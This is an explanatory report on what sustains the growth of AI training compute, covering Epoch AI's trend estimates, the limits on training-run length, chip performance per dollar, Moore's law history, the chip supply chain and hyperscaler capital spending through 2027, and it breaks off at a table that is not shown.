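# What sustains the growth of AI training compute: investment incentives and supply-chain risks

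## How fast AI training compute has grown and what drives it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train one AI model. During training, a computer adjusts numbers inside the model, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Engineers count each multiplication or addition as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

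OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26, or some 1,600 times as much. Developers pay for larger training runs because they have reliably produced better models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps the main public databases on training compute, estimated in 2024 that about two thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models came from increases in scale. How long the growth can continue depends on money, chips and electricity, which do not all grow at the same pace.

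### The trend and its uncertainty

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. "Frontier" here means the five models with the most training compute at the time of their release. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence range of 4× to 6× a year. Over five years, 4× compounds to about a thousandfold and 6× to nearly eight thousandfold.

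The growth rate also depends on which models are counted and from what date. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that training compute for the ten largest models of every kind grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, but only 4.2× a year after about 2018. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, lowers the later figure to 3.3×. Training compute for language models grew faster than for the rest of the field until it caught up around mid-2020, and then grew about 5× a year, with a range of 3.1× to 7.3×. This makes 2020 a sensible starting year for the trend, though choosing different models or dates could easily lower the estimate from 5× to 4× a year.

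Growth in training compute is least certain for the most recent period. Frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited from that point on, and the recent figures are outsiders' estimates. Grok 4 was still the largest known run on Epoch AI's list in 2026. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year from there, the largest run by December 2026 would be close to 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of anything on that list. Such a run may well exist, but the growth rate of 5× a year since 2020 is well measured only up to early 2025 and is closer to an extrapolation after that.

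### Splitting the growth by money

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. Performance per dollar, the computing capacity that one dollar of chip spending buys, has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2× a year, which almost exactly matches the observed trend.

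The match is less exact than it looks because the two figures cover different periods. The 1.49× comes from chips sold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a range of 1.36× to 1.66×. Epoch AI states no starting year for the 3.5×. Performance per dollar also grew unevenly over those three years. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of chips from the American designer Nvidia. The measure uses chip prices and the peak speeds on specification sheets, so it leaves out the cost of everything around the chip and the speed that developers get in practice.

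Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 1.32× a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Multiplying this slower, longer-run rate by the 3.5× annual growth in training cost gives 4.6×, still within the 4× to 6× range. The cost figure is less certain. An older Epoch AI series, which starts in 2016 and includes many smaller models, shows training cost growing only 2.4× a year, which is too slow to produce fivefold compute growth at any plausible rate of chip improvement.

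Comparing individual models gives a similar split between spending and performance per dollar. The same older series estimates that the compute cost about $2 million for GPT-3 and about $500 million for Grok 4, in 2023 dollars. Between May 2020 and July 2025, the record training run grew about 1,600-fold in compute and 250-fold in cost. That is 4.2× per year for compute and about 3× for cost, which leaves 1.4× for performance per dollar. These yearly rates are lower than in the headline trend, but on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in both calculations.

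Rising spending therefore drives most of the trend. If developers froze their budgets, chips would keep improving for a while, but at 1.49× a year the next fivefold increase in training compute would take four years instead of one.

### Splitting the growth by machines

In the data center, the same growth can come from more chips, faster chips, longer training runs, or running chips closer to their peak speed. Epoch AI estimated how much each of the first three contributed for the largest models released since 2018. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the shares use the same logarithmic scale as before.

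| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about two fifths |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about a third |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about a quarter |

The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, but training compute in this sample grew 4.2× a year. The gap arises because many developers disclosed only some of these numbers. For models with all three on record, the product grew 4.3× a year, close to the growth in training compute. The remaining factor is utilization, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, which is below 100% partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Utilization seems to have improved by about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models have estimates, and Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown.

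These factors do not correspond one to one with the money terms. More chips and longer runs both raise cost. Faster chips raise performance per dollar by less than they raise speed, because each new generation also costs more per chip.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Of these factors, run length is closest to its limit, because developers can gain by waiting to start. A developer who starts a year-long run today commits to today's training methods and, largely, to today's chips. A rival who starts six months later and finishes on the same day has half the time but better methods and hardware. Beyond a certain run length, starting later produces a better model.

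Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a training run that must end on a fixed date is most valuable if it lasts about 8.6 months. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms make each unit of compute 3× more effective per year and that hardware provides 1.35× more compute per dollar per year, for a combined rate of improvement of r = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40. A run of L years has to start L years before the end date, with methods and chips that are only e^(−rL) times as effective as those available at the end. The value of the run is therefore proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is largest when L = 1/r, or 0.71 years. With the more recent hardware figure of 1.49×, the best length drops to 8.0 months.

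The inputs are uncertain, especially the rate of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI puts at 2× to 6× a year, so the estimated limit ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. At that pace, runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. The early end of that range has already passed, so some labs may have stopped lengthening their runs. In the model, a run is fixed from its first day, but Epoch AI believes developers can add new chips partway through with some engineering effort. Epoch AI therefore left growing budgets out of the calculation; including them would have shortened the limit.

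Epoch AI warns that longer training runs supplied about a third of past growth in compute. The table supports this for the period since 2018, when run length grew 1.53× a year. Since 2020, run length has grown 1.4× a year, which accounts for only about a fifth of the fivefold annual growth in compute. The more recent share seems the better guide to how much growth would be lost if runs stopped getting longer.

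If run length stops growing and everything else continues as before, training compute will grow 3.6× a year instead of 5×. To keep the 5× pace, the number of chips in each run would have to grow by an extra factor of 1.4 each year. Developers could achieve this by building their clusters faster or spreading one run over several sites. The cost charged to each run would barely change, since a thousand chips for two months cost about as much as two thousand chips for one. But each run would need more chips at once, and somebody would have to pay for them up front.

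### Training runs grow faster than the supply of chips

Adding up different kinds of chips requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI calculates it for the *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. It chose 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format, because the major labs now use them widely for both training and inference (running a finished model to answer users). A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores differences in memory, networking and software, all of which affect real speed. The database also counts chips on delivery, which may be weeks or months before they are switched on.

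By this measure, new supply (the computing power of the chips sold each quarter) has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, during the rush after ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

The 2.5× annual growth in chip supply is measured in H100-equivalents, so it already includes improvements in chips. Compute for the largest single runs grows 5× a year, and apart from small gains in utilization, the difference has to come from runs that last longer or use a larger share of all chips. Longer runs currently contribute a factor of about 1.4 a year, so the share has to grow by about another 1.4× a year. Once runs reach their maximum length, the share has to double every year to sustain 5× growth. The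 installed stock, meaning all chips in operation, has lately grown a bit faster than new supply, and Epoch AI estimates that it about tripled in 2025. At that rate the share could rise more slowly, but it would still have to rise.

A single training run could still take a larger share of the world's AI chips. An H100 can perform about 2×10^15 8-bit operations a second at its peak, so Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP would have occupied about 95,000 H100s for a month at full speed, or for three months at a third of full speed. Roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, so a run of that size needs less than one percent of them. That share could in principle double seven times, but the practical limit is much lower. A lab can train only on chips that it owns or rents, it needs many of those for research and inference, and the five best-supplied labs together probably had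 less than half of the world's stock. The present gap between 5× and 2.5× can last for some years, but not indefinitely. When it closes, the growth of training compute will depend directly on how fast the industry can make and install chips.

### The supply chain, from lithography to power

Making and installing those chips takes seven main steps.

1. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit features smaller than a virus onto silicon wafers.
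2. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture processors, and it has about 90% of the world's output of leading-edge chips, those made with the newest processes.
3. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough.
4. TSMC also leads in advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory closely in one unit; its version is called CoWoS.
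5. Server makers mount the packaged chips together with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and Nvidia, which designs chips but leaves their manufacture to TSMC, supplies about two thirds of the computing capacity inside.
6. Data centers house and connect the servers, and five large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.
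7. Power plants and grids supply about 1,000 watts for each chip at full load and roughly as much again for the equipment around it, and here no single company dominates, because electricity is a local business.

Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its leading-edge processor output, which suggests that packaging and memory were limiting production.

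The steps also differ in lead time, the time between deciding to invest and having usable capacity. In existing factories, TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. A gigawatt-scale data center, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. A company that wants one running in late 2028 has to commit to it now, before it knows what the chips will cost or how much its customers will pay.

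## Moore's law and the rising cost of better chips

A company planning a data center for 2028 has to guess how much computing a dollar of chips will buy then. For about fifty years, buyers could base such guesses on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up digital circuits, and a chip with twice as many can do roughly twice as much at once.

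### From forecast to target

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, made the forecast now known as Moore's law in a trade magazine in 1965. Moore reasoned that processing a piece of silicon costs about the same however many components engineers print on it, so adding components makes each one cheaper. Eventually, though, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Each generation of manufacturing technology therefore has a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component. Moore plotted five data points, saw that this number was doubling every year, and extended the line for ten years, from about 64 components to 65,000. By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing memory chips with 32,000 components, according to Chris Mack's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* in IEEE Spectrum. That year Moore slowed the forecast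 to a doubling every two years.

In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2021) explains the law's effect on prices with an identity: the cost of a transistor equals the cost of processing a unit of silicon area multiplied by the area the transistor occupies. Until the mid-1990s, the industry introduced a new "node", or generation of manufacturing technology, about every three years. Each node shrank the smallest printable feature by 30%, so a transistor became 0.7 times as long and as wide and took up half the area. Processing costs per unit of area rose only slowly, so the cost of a transistor halved every three years, or fell 21% a year.

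No company could create a node alone, because different companies made the lithography machines, chemicals, design software and test equipment, which all had to be ready at the same time. In 1992 the American industry association, worried about Japanese competition, sponsored a shared technology roadmap. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. According to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, groups of experts listed what each technology had to achieve over the next 15 years. They colored a target white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if researchers knew of one that could be manufactured, and red if nobody did. Engineers called a row of red targets a "red brick wall", and research money could go toward solving those problems years before manufacturers reached them. In the 2001 roadmap, the wall for memory cells was 12 years away. Researchers had a solution by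 2007, and the industry got past the wall by 2013.

### Was it a self-fulfilling prophecy?

The historian Cyrus Mody argues in *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* (IEEE Spectrum) that companies kept to the schedule of Moore's law largely because each believed that its suppliers and competitors would. Intel worked to spread that belief. According to Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Moore and his associates promoted the law and set up the roadmaps because Intel could stay on schedule only if the makers of its materials and equipment did too.

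The best evidence for this view is that in the mid-1990s, soon after the roadmaps began, new nodes started to arrive every two years instead of every three. This implies that transistor costs fell almost 30% a year instead of 21%. Flamm credits the roadmaps for the change, but Intel also had its own reason to move to a two-year cycle, because it had fallen as much as three years behind the memory makers in manufacturing. It caught up in 1997.

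The prophecy explains much less about the years before 1990. Mollick (2006) interviewed Moore, who said of the 1975 forecast, "I don't think anyone was paying any attention to it." The law also stayed accurate partly because people changed the doubling time and the kind of chip they used to measure it. Mollick attributes the pace in the early 1980s to competition. Japanese companies brought a new generation of memory chips to market almost two years before most of their American rivals. Production costs fell quickly with volume, so latecomers had to sell at falling prices while their own costs were still high. If the Americans had been alone in the market, their delays would have postponed the whole generation.

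The view that Moore's law was self-fulfilling seems roughly right for the period from 1992 to 2014, when a common target probably helped to shorten the cycle by up to a third. The target worked only as long as engineers could find ways to meet it and customers paid for the results. The experts relaxed their targets for memory cells in 2003 and 2005, and again from 2011, because engineers could not meet them. By 2017 the nearest red brick wall for those cells was four years away.

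### What each doubling cost

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research the chip industry needed to keep up the pace of Moore's law. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of transistor density divided by the effective number of researchers. They assumed a constant growth rate of 35% a year, which is a doubling every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of skilled people the companies could have hired with all their research spending, including what they spent on laboratories and machines.

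By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so a doubling in 2014 needed 18 times as many researchers as one in 1971. This estimate depends on how much of the research at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung counts as chip research. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions and found industry-wide increases of 8-fold to 26-fold. Intel's research effort alone rose 347-fold, but Intel was a small young company in 1971, so its increase is a poor guide to the industry's.

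Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes the claim that ideas have become harder to find. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, and it argues that there was never much reason to expect the next doubling, from 32 million to 64 million, to take no more work than the first. The objection seems fair, but somebody still had to pay for 18 times as much research to keep density growing at the same rate. That is an increase of about 7% a year over 43 years, which an industry can afford while its sales are growing quickly.

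The price of a new factory rose faster than that, doubling about every four years, or 19% a year, and reaching $14 billion in 2015, according to Kyu. For decades this did not make silicon more expensive, because factories also produced more. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2015 that lithography machines cost 100 times as much as 35 years earlier but worked 100 times as fast. The share of chips that worked rose from about 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%, and manufacturers moved to larger wafers, the silicon disks from which they cut the chips.

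A company can spread the cost of an advanced chip factory only if it sells enough chips to keep the factory busy, and fewer and fewer companies could. TSMC, founded in 1987, addressed this problem by making chips for many designers, so that one customer's failed product did not leave its machines idle. Companies that designed and made their own chips risked both a failed product and an idle factory, and many of them stopped upgrading their factories. Some contract manufacturers dropped out too, including GlobalFoundries, which abandoned its 7-nanometer node in 2018. Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors.

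The cost of designing an advanced chip also rose, from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014, according to one estimate that Flamm cites. This matters less for AI chips than for most others, because they sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Spread over a million chips, $270 million adds $270 to the cost of each.

### What ended in 2004 and after 2012

Shrinking transistors used to make chips faster as well as cheaper. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained why in 1974. If engineers divide a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by k, the transistor switches k times as fast, uses 1/k² of the power and takes up 1/k² of the area. Power per square millimeter stays constant, so a denser, faster chip runs no hotter than the old one.

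This stopped working in the early 2000s. Once transistors were smaller than about 100 nanometers, electrons leaked through them even when they were switched off. To limit the leakage, engineers could no longer lower the voltage as much. Each transistor's power use then fell more slowly than its area, so power density rose, and by 2004 heat had ended the rapid growth of clock speeds. The performance of Intel's desktop processors on standard tests had improved by about 60% a year in the late 1990s. Flamm calculates that it improved by only 17% to 25% a year from 2005 to 2016.

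Chip makers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only when programmers can divide a task into parts that run at the same time, and a lot of ordinary software does not divide well. AI training does, because it relies on multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves many small multiplications that do not depend on each other. AI developers could therefore keep benefiting from denser chips long after the gains had shrunk for most other users.

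The fall in cost per transistor may have slowed or stopped around 2012, but the evidence is contradictory. Intel's figures show no slowdown up to 2014. Its processing costs per unit of area rose 14% a year between its 2012 and 2014 nodes, but the area per transistor fell 31% a year, so each transistor still became 22% cheaper a year. Nvidia and AMD, which bought their chips from contract manufacturers, complained publicly that costs were no longer falling as they used to. They skipped the next node and kept their graphics chips at 28 nanometers from 2011 to 2016. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites a consultancy's estimate that cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nanometers.

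The estimates disagree partly because some include the fixed costs of design and others only manufacturing. Intel was also presenting its figures to its own shareholders. Flamm concludes that costs began to fall much more slowly, which seems the safest reading. The slowdown in new nodes is easier to see, since the two-year cycle ended in 2014 and Intel then needed about five years for its next node.

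### Where the gains come from now

AI chips kept improving anyway. Their peak performance doubled every 2.3 years, according to Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Part of this gain still comes from more transistors and better manufacturing. Much of the rest comes from circuits specialized for multiplying matrices and from storing each number in fewer bits.

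Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, gives an idea of how much shorter number formats and specialized circuits each contributed. It can do 6.7×10^13 ordinary 32-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI. Its specialized circuits, called tensor cores, can do about 2×10^15 8-bit operations a second, or 30 times as many. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, the shorter format would explain a factor of 4 and the specialized circuits the remaining factor of about 7.

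Designers can't repeat either gain for long. Once multiplication circuits fill most of a chip's working area, more multiplications require more transistors. Smaller number formats will run out even sooner. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Eight bits can represent 256 values, but four bits, which Nvidia's newest chips support, can represent only 16. Training consists of many tiny corrections, and rounding to so few values can erase them.

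Chip makers also build larger packages. A lithography machine can print a chip of at most about eight square centimeters, so Nvidia's Blackwell joins two chips of nearly that size in one package. This roughly doubles both the performance and the silicon, so the cost per operation hardly falls. The heat from both chips also has to leave through one package. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which is a little slower than the recent growth in performance per dollar. If both rates hold, the chips that a fixed budget buys will need about 6% more electricity each year.

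Faster links between chips, and between chips and memory, also help by reducing the time chips spend waiting for data, but they don't raise peak speed. Constantin put typical utilization at 30% to 75% in 2023. Even perfect links could make a training run at 40% utilization at most 2.5 times as fast.

Even keeping utilization steady takes constant effort, because processors have improved much faster than memory. Constantin reports that over twenty years, peak processor speed rose 90,000-fold, while the speed of ordinary memory rose only 30-fold. High-bandwidth memory narrows the gap, but in 2023 the most advanced kind cost $120 per gigabyte, compared with $3 for ordinary memory. Heat makes it difficult to stack this memory higher, because hot memory loses data sooner and the chip has to refresh it more often, which produces more heat.

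### What buyers got for their money

Nearly all of the 49% annual growth in performance per dollar came after mid-2024. Epoch AI calculates the figure from all purchases in a quarter. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers used, so switching to a shorter number format does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance.

In the second quarter of 2024, 70% of spending still went to the H100 and H200, much the same product as a year earlier. Another tenth went to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules and that offered only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, so average performance per dollar hardly changed. Blackwell's share of spending then rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and the average dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more performance than in 2024.

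| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200, early 2023 | 0.80 | Sale price |
| Nvidia H100/H200, late 2025 | 1.00 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | 2.33 | Sale price |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | Cost to Amazon |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | Cost to Google |

These figures reflect both technical progress and pricing. If m is the share of the price that the seller keeps as margin, performance per dollar paid equals performance per dollar of production cost multiplied by (1 − m). A seller who cuts its margin from 70% to 60% gives buyers a third more computing for their money, even if the chip and its production cost stay the same.

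Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, that price drop alone gave buyers 25% more performance per dollar. Moving from the H100 to the GB300 gave them another factor of 2.33, or about four fifths of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. It is harder to say how much of that factor is technical progress, because Nvidia's margin may have changed. The chips improved by more than 2.33 times per dollar of production cost if Nvidia took a larger margin on Blackwell than on the H100, and by less if it took a smaller one. Epoch AI describes Nvidia's margin as relatively high but gives no figure.

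A comparison with Google's chips gives a rough guess at Nvidia's margin. At the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, a TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300. If the two chips cost about the same to make per unit of performance, Nvidia would be keeping about 60% of its price. Those costs may well differ, and Google's figure excludes its design spending. Still, it's likely that much of the price of Nvidia chips is margin, and that competition could return some of it to buyers.

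### If spending stood still

The 49% rate may be too high as a long-run estimate because it includes the jump to Blackwell. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave its lower estimate of around 30% in October 2024, just before Blackwell chips began to sell in volume. However, a longer comparison supports the 49% rate. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which also works out to 49% a year over nine years.

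With a fixed budget, training compute would probably grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year. Over five years it would grow 4 to 8 times, compared with about 3,000 times at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measures. Developers could make a one-time gain by training with lower-precision numbers, since each halving of the bits per number roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Lower margins could also provide a one-time gain: if Nvidia sold the GB300 at the production cost guessed above, buyers would get 2.5 times as much compute for their money, equal to a little over two years of progress at the recent rate.

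Chips might not keep improving at the same rate if AI companies stopped increasing their orders for a long time, because chip makers pay for better chips out of growing sales. Their research effort had to rise by about 7% a year to keep transistor density growing at a constant rate, and each new generation of factories cost more than the last. The generation already in development would still arrive, since most of the money for it has been spent. Later generations would depend on whether TSMC and its suppliers still expected enough demand to pay for them.

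## The large cloud companies' spending, 2023 to 2027

Most demand for AI chips comes from five large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They use part of the computing capacity themselves and rent out the rest, much of it to frontier labs. They record the cost as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings.

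### How much they spend

Hyperscaler capex was $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and will be about $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard. That is a fivefold increase in three years, or 1.7× a year, with growth speeding up each year. Vanguard doesn't name the hyperscalers, but they are probably these five companies, because its total for 2020 ($97 billion) nearly matches the $95 billion that FactSet (2026) gives for them in fiscal 2020. Some of the capex has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouse robots and satellites.

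For 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds these up to $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their plans, they need to spend another $205 billion or more in the last quarter, about as much as in the record third quarter. Microsoft lowered its guidance by $5 billion in October, but only because other companies were late delivering data center capacity to it. Oracle, whose financial year ends in May, plans to spend $90–95 billion in the year to May 2027, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*.

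Forecasts for 2027 range from $1 trillion to over $1.5 trillion, partly because they cover different companies. The lowest is Fitzgerald's own guess for the four companies. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports on research by S&P Global Ratings, which counts SpaceX as a sixth hyperscaler. The highest forecast, from the research firm TrendForce, includes four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

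| Companies | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740bn | about $1tn | Fitzgerald |
| Probably those four and Oracle | $777bn | about $1.1tn | Vanguard |
| Those five and SpaceX | – | over $1.3tn | Gibson |
| Those five and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957bn | over $1.5tn | Telecompaper |

The Chinese companies explain only part of the gap. TrendForce recently raised its forecast for its group's capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, while Vanguard reports an analyst consensus that implies 42%.

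In the United States, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If this spending grew 1.7× a year and the economy grew about 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, AI's share of GDP would grow about 1.6× a year, reaching 3.6% by early 2028 and about 9% by early 2030. All American business investment is only about 14% of GDP, so growth at this rate can continue for perhaps a few more years.

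### Why they keep raising it

Customers have signed contracts for much of the new capacity before it exists. Microsoft's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, reached $677 billion in September, up 73% from a year earlier (王, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, 2026). Oracle's was $664 billion (24/7 Wall St., *Oracle Q1 FY2027*, 2026), and that of AWS, Amazon's cloud unit, was $578 billion (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026). The three backlogs total about $1.9 trillion, or four times what the three companies plan to spend in a year.

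However, a backlog is weaker security than its size suggests, because it counts revenue before costs and the money arrives slowly. Oracle expects about half of its backlog to become revenue within 36 months. FactSet warns that the companies also depend heavily on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to raise money to pay their bills.

The large cloud companies could apparently sell more computing than they have. In the third quarter of 2026, sales grew 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud, which now also sells Google's TPU chips as complete systems. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

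An executive defending a $220 billion budget has an incentive to say this, so prices are better evidence. Oracle's contracts for some AI chips expired between June and August, and it renewed or resold all of that capacity at prices 20% higher, although most of the chips were at least four years old. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, because new ones offer more performance for the same money, so the increase suggests a real shortage.

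Some of the spending protects older businesses. Google Search brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and a rival's AI assistant could take part of that. If everything Alphabet buys for $200 billion in 2026 lasts six years, the life that Alphabet assumes for its servers, it costs about $33 billion a year. Even if all search revenue were profit, the purchase would have to save about an eighth of that revenue to be justified by defense alone, and the spending in 2027 would have to save as much again. Defense therefore probably explains only part of the budget. Amazon has a similar motive, because Jassy reports that customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary computing and storage, and Amazon could lose some of those sales if it lost the customers' AI business.

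Shareholders have become warier of the spending. Alphabet's shares dipped in July, when its free cash flow turned negative and it raised its capex forecast (Kataria 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). They fell 12.6% on October 29, the day after its next results. Amazon's fell 7% in after-hours trading that evening, despite the fastest growth at AWS in nearly five years. Alphabet's advertising revenue and Amazon's sales forecast had also disappointed investors, so capex explains only part of these falls. But Meta's shares rose 17% in the first half of July, when reports spread that it might rent out spare computing capacity. Investors seem to welcome AI spending if they expect it to bring in revenue soon.

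Falling share prices have not yet changed the companies' plans. After the dip in July, Alphabet kept its 2026 guidance and repeated that it would spend significantly more in 2027. Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, which makes it hard for other shareholders to force a change. Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), so it could raise money without weakening its founder's control.

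Many executives also believe that building too little would cost more than building too much, as Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024. Jassy calls AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and concedes that it would be more convenient to spread the capex over 25 years.

Deciding how much capacity to build resembles a textbook problem in which a newspaper seller has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one. If u is the profit lost on each unit of demand a company can't serve, and o is the loss on each idle unit of capacity, the company does best by building enough to cover demand with probability u/(u + o). If a unit of shortage costs three times as much as a unit of idle capacity, that probability is 75%, and a company that chooses correctly will still have too much capacity three times out of four. Idle data centers would therefore not prove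 that the decision to build them was wrong.

The argument holds only if idle capacity is cheap. Buildings keep most of their value, but a chip that sits idle for a year loses about a third of its value if chips keep improving at the recent rate, because new ones then offer 1.49 times the performance per dollar. FactSet expects processors and servers to make up about 60% of capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022, so overbuilding is becoming more expensive.

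### When two companies both overspend

Rivalry can lead companies to spend too much even if they judge demand correctly. Suppose two cloud companies can each spend another $100 billion on new capacity. A company that builds earns N billion dollars from new business over the life of the equipment. It also takes business worth T billion dollars from its rival, but only if the rival doesn't build. The table shows each company's gain or loss in billions of dollars when T is 40.

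| Company A | Company B | If N = 80 | If N = 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | A +20, B −40 | A +70, B −40 |
| Holds back | Builds | A −40, B +20 | A −40, B +70 |
| Builds | Builds | A −20, B −20 | A +30, B +30 |

If B holds back, A gains N + T − 100 by building and nothing by holding back. If B builds, A gets N − 100 by building and −T by holding back. Either way, A does better to build whenever N + T is more than 100, and the same is true for B. If both build, each gets N − 100. So when N is less than 100 but N + T is more than 100, both companies overspend, and both would be better off if both held back. If N alone is more than 100, the extra spending is profitable.

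Companies caught in the unprofitable case can't easily bargain their way out, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on limiting capacity.

Sold-out capacity and rising rents for old chips suggest that new business is currently worth more than it costs. However, N has to be the value of new business after every company has built. All five are expanding at once, and if their combined capacity outgrows demand, rents will fall for everybody, so today's rents are weak evidence of what a data center opening in 2028 will earn.

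### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Until recently, the companies could pay for all their capital expenditure (capex) out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so capex as a share of operating cash flow grew about 38% a year (1.70/1.23 ≈ 1.38). Epoch AI projected that this share would reach 100% around the third quarter of 2026.

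The crossing happened when it was projected to. The table combines 王's free cash flow figures for four of the companies with 24/7 Wall St.'s figure for Oracle, whose quarter ended in August.

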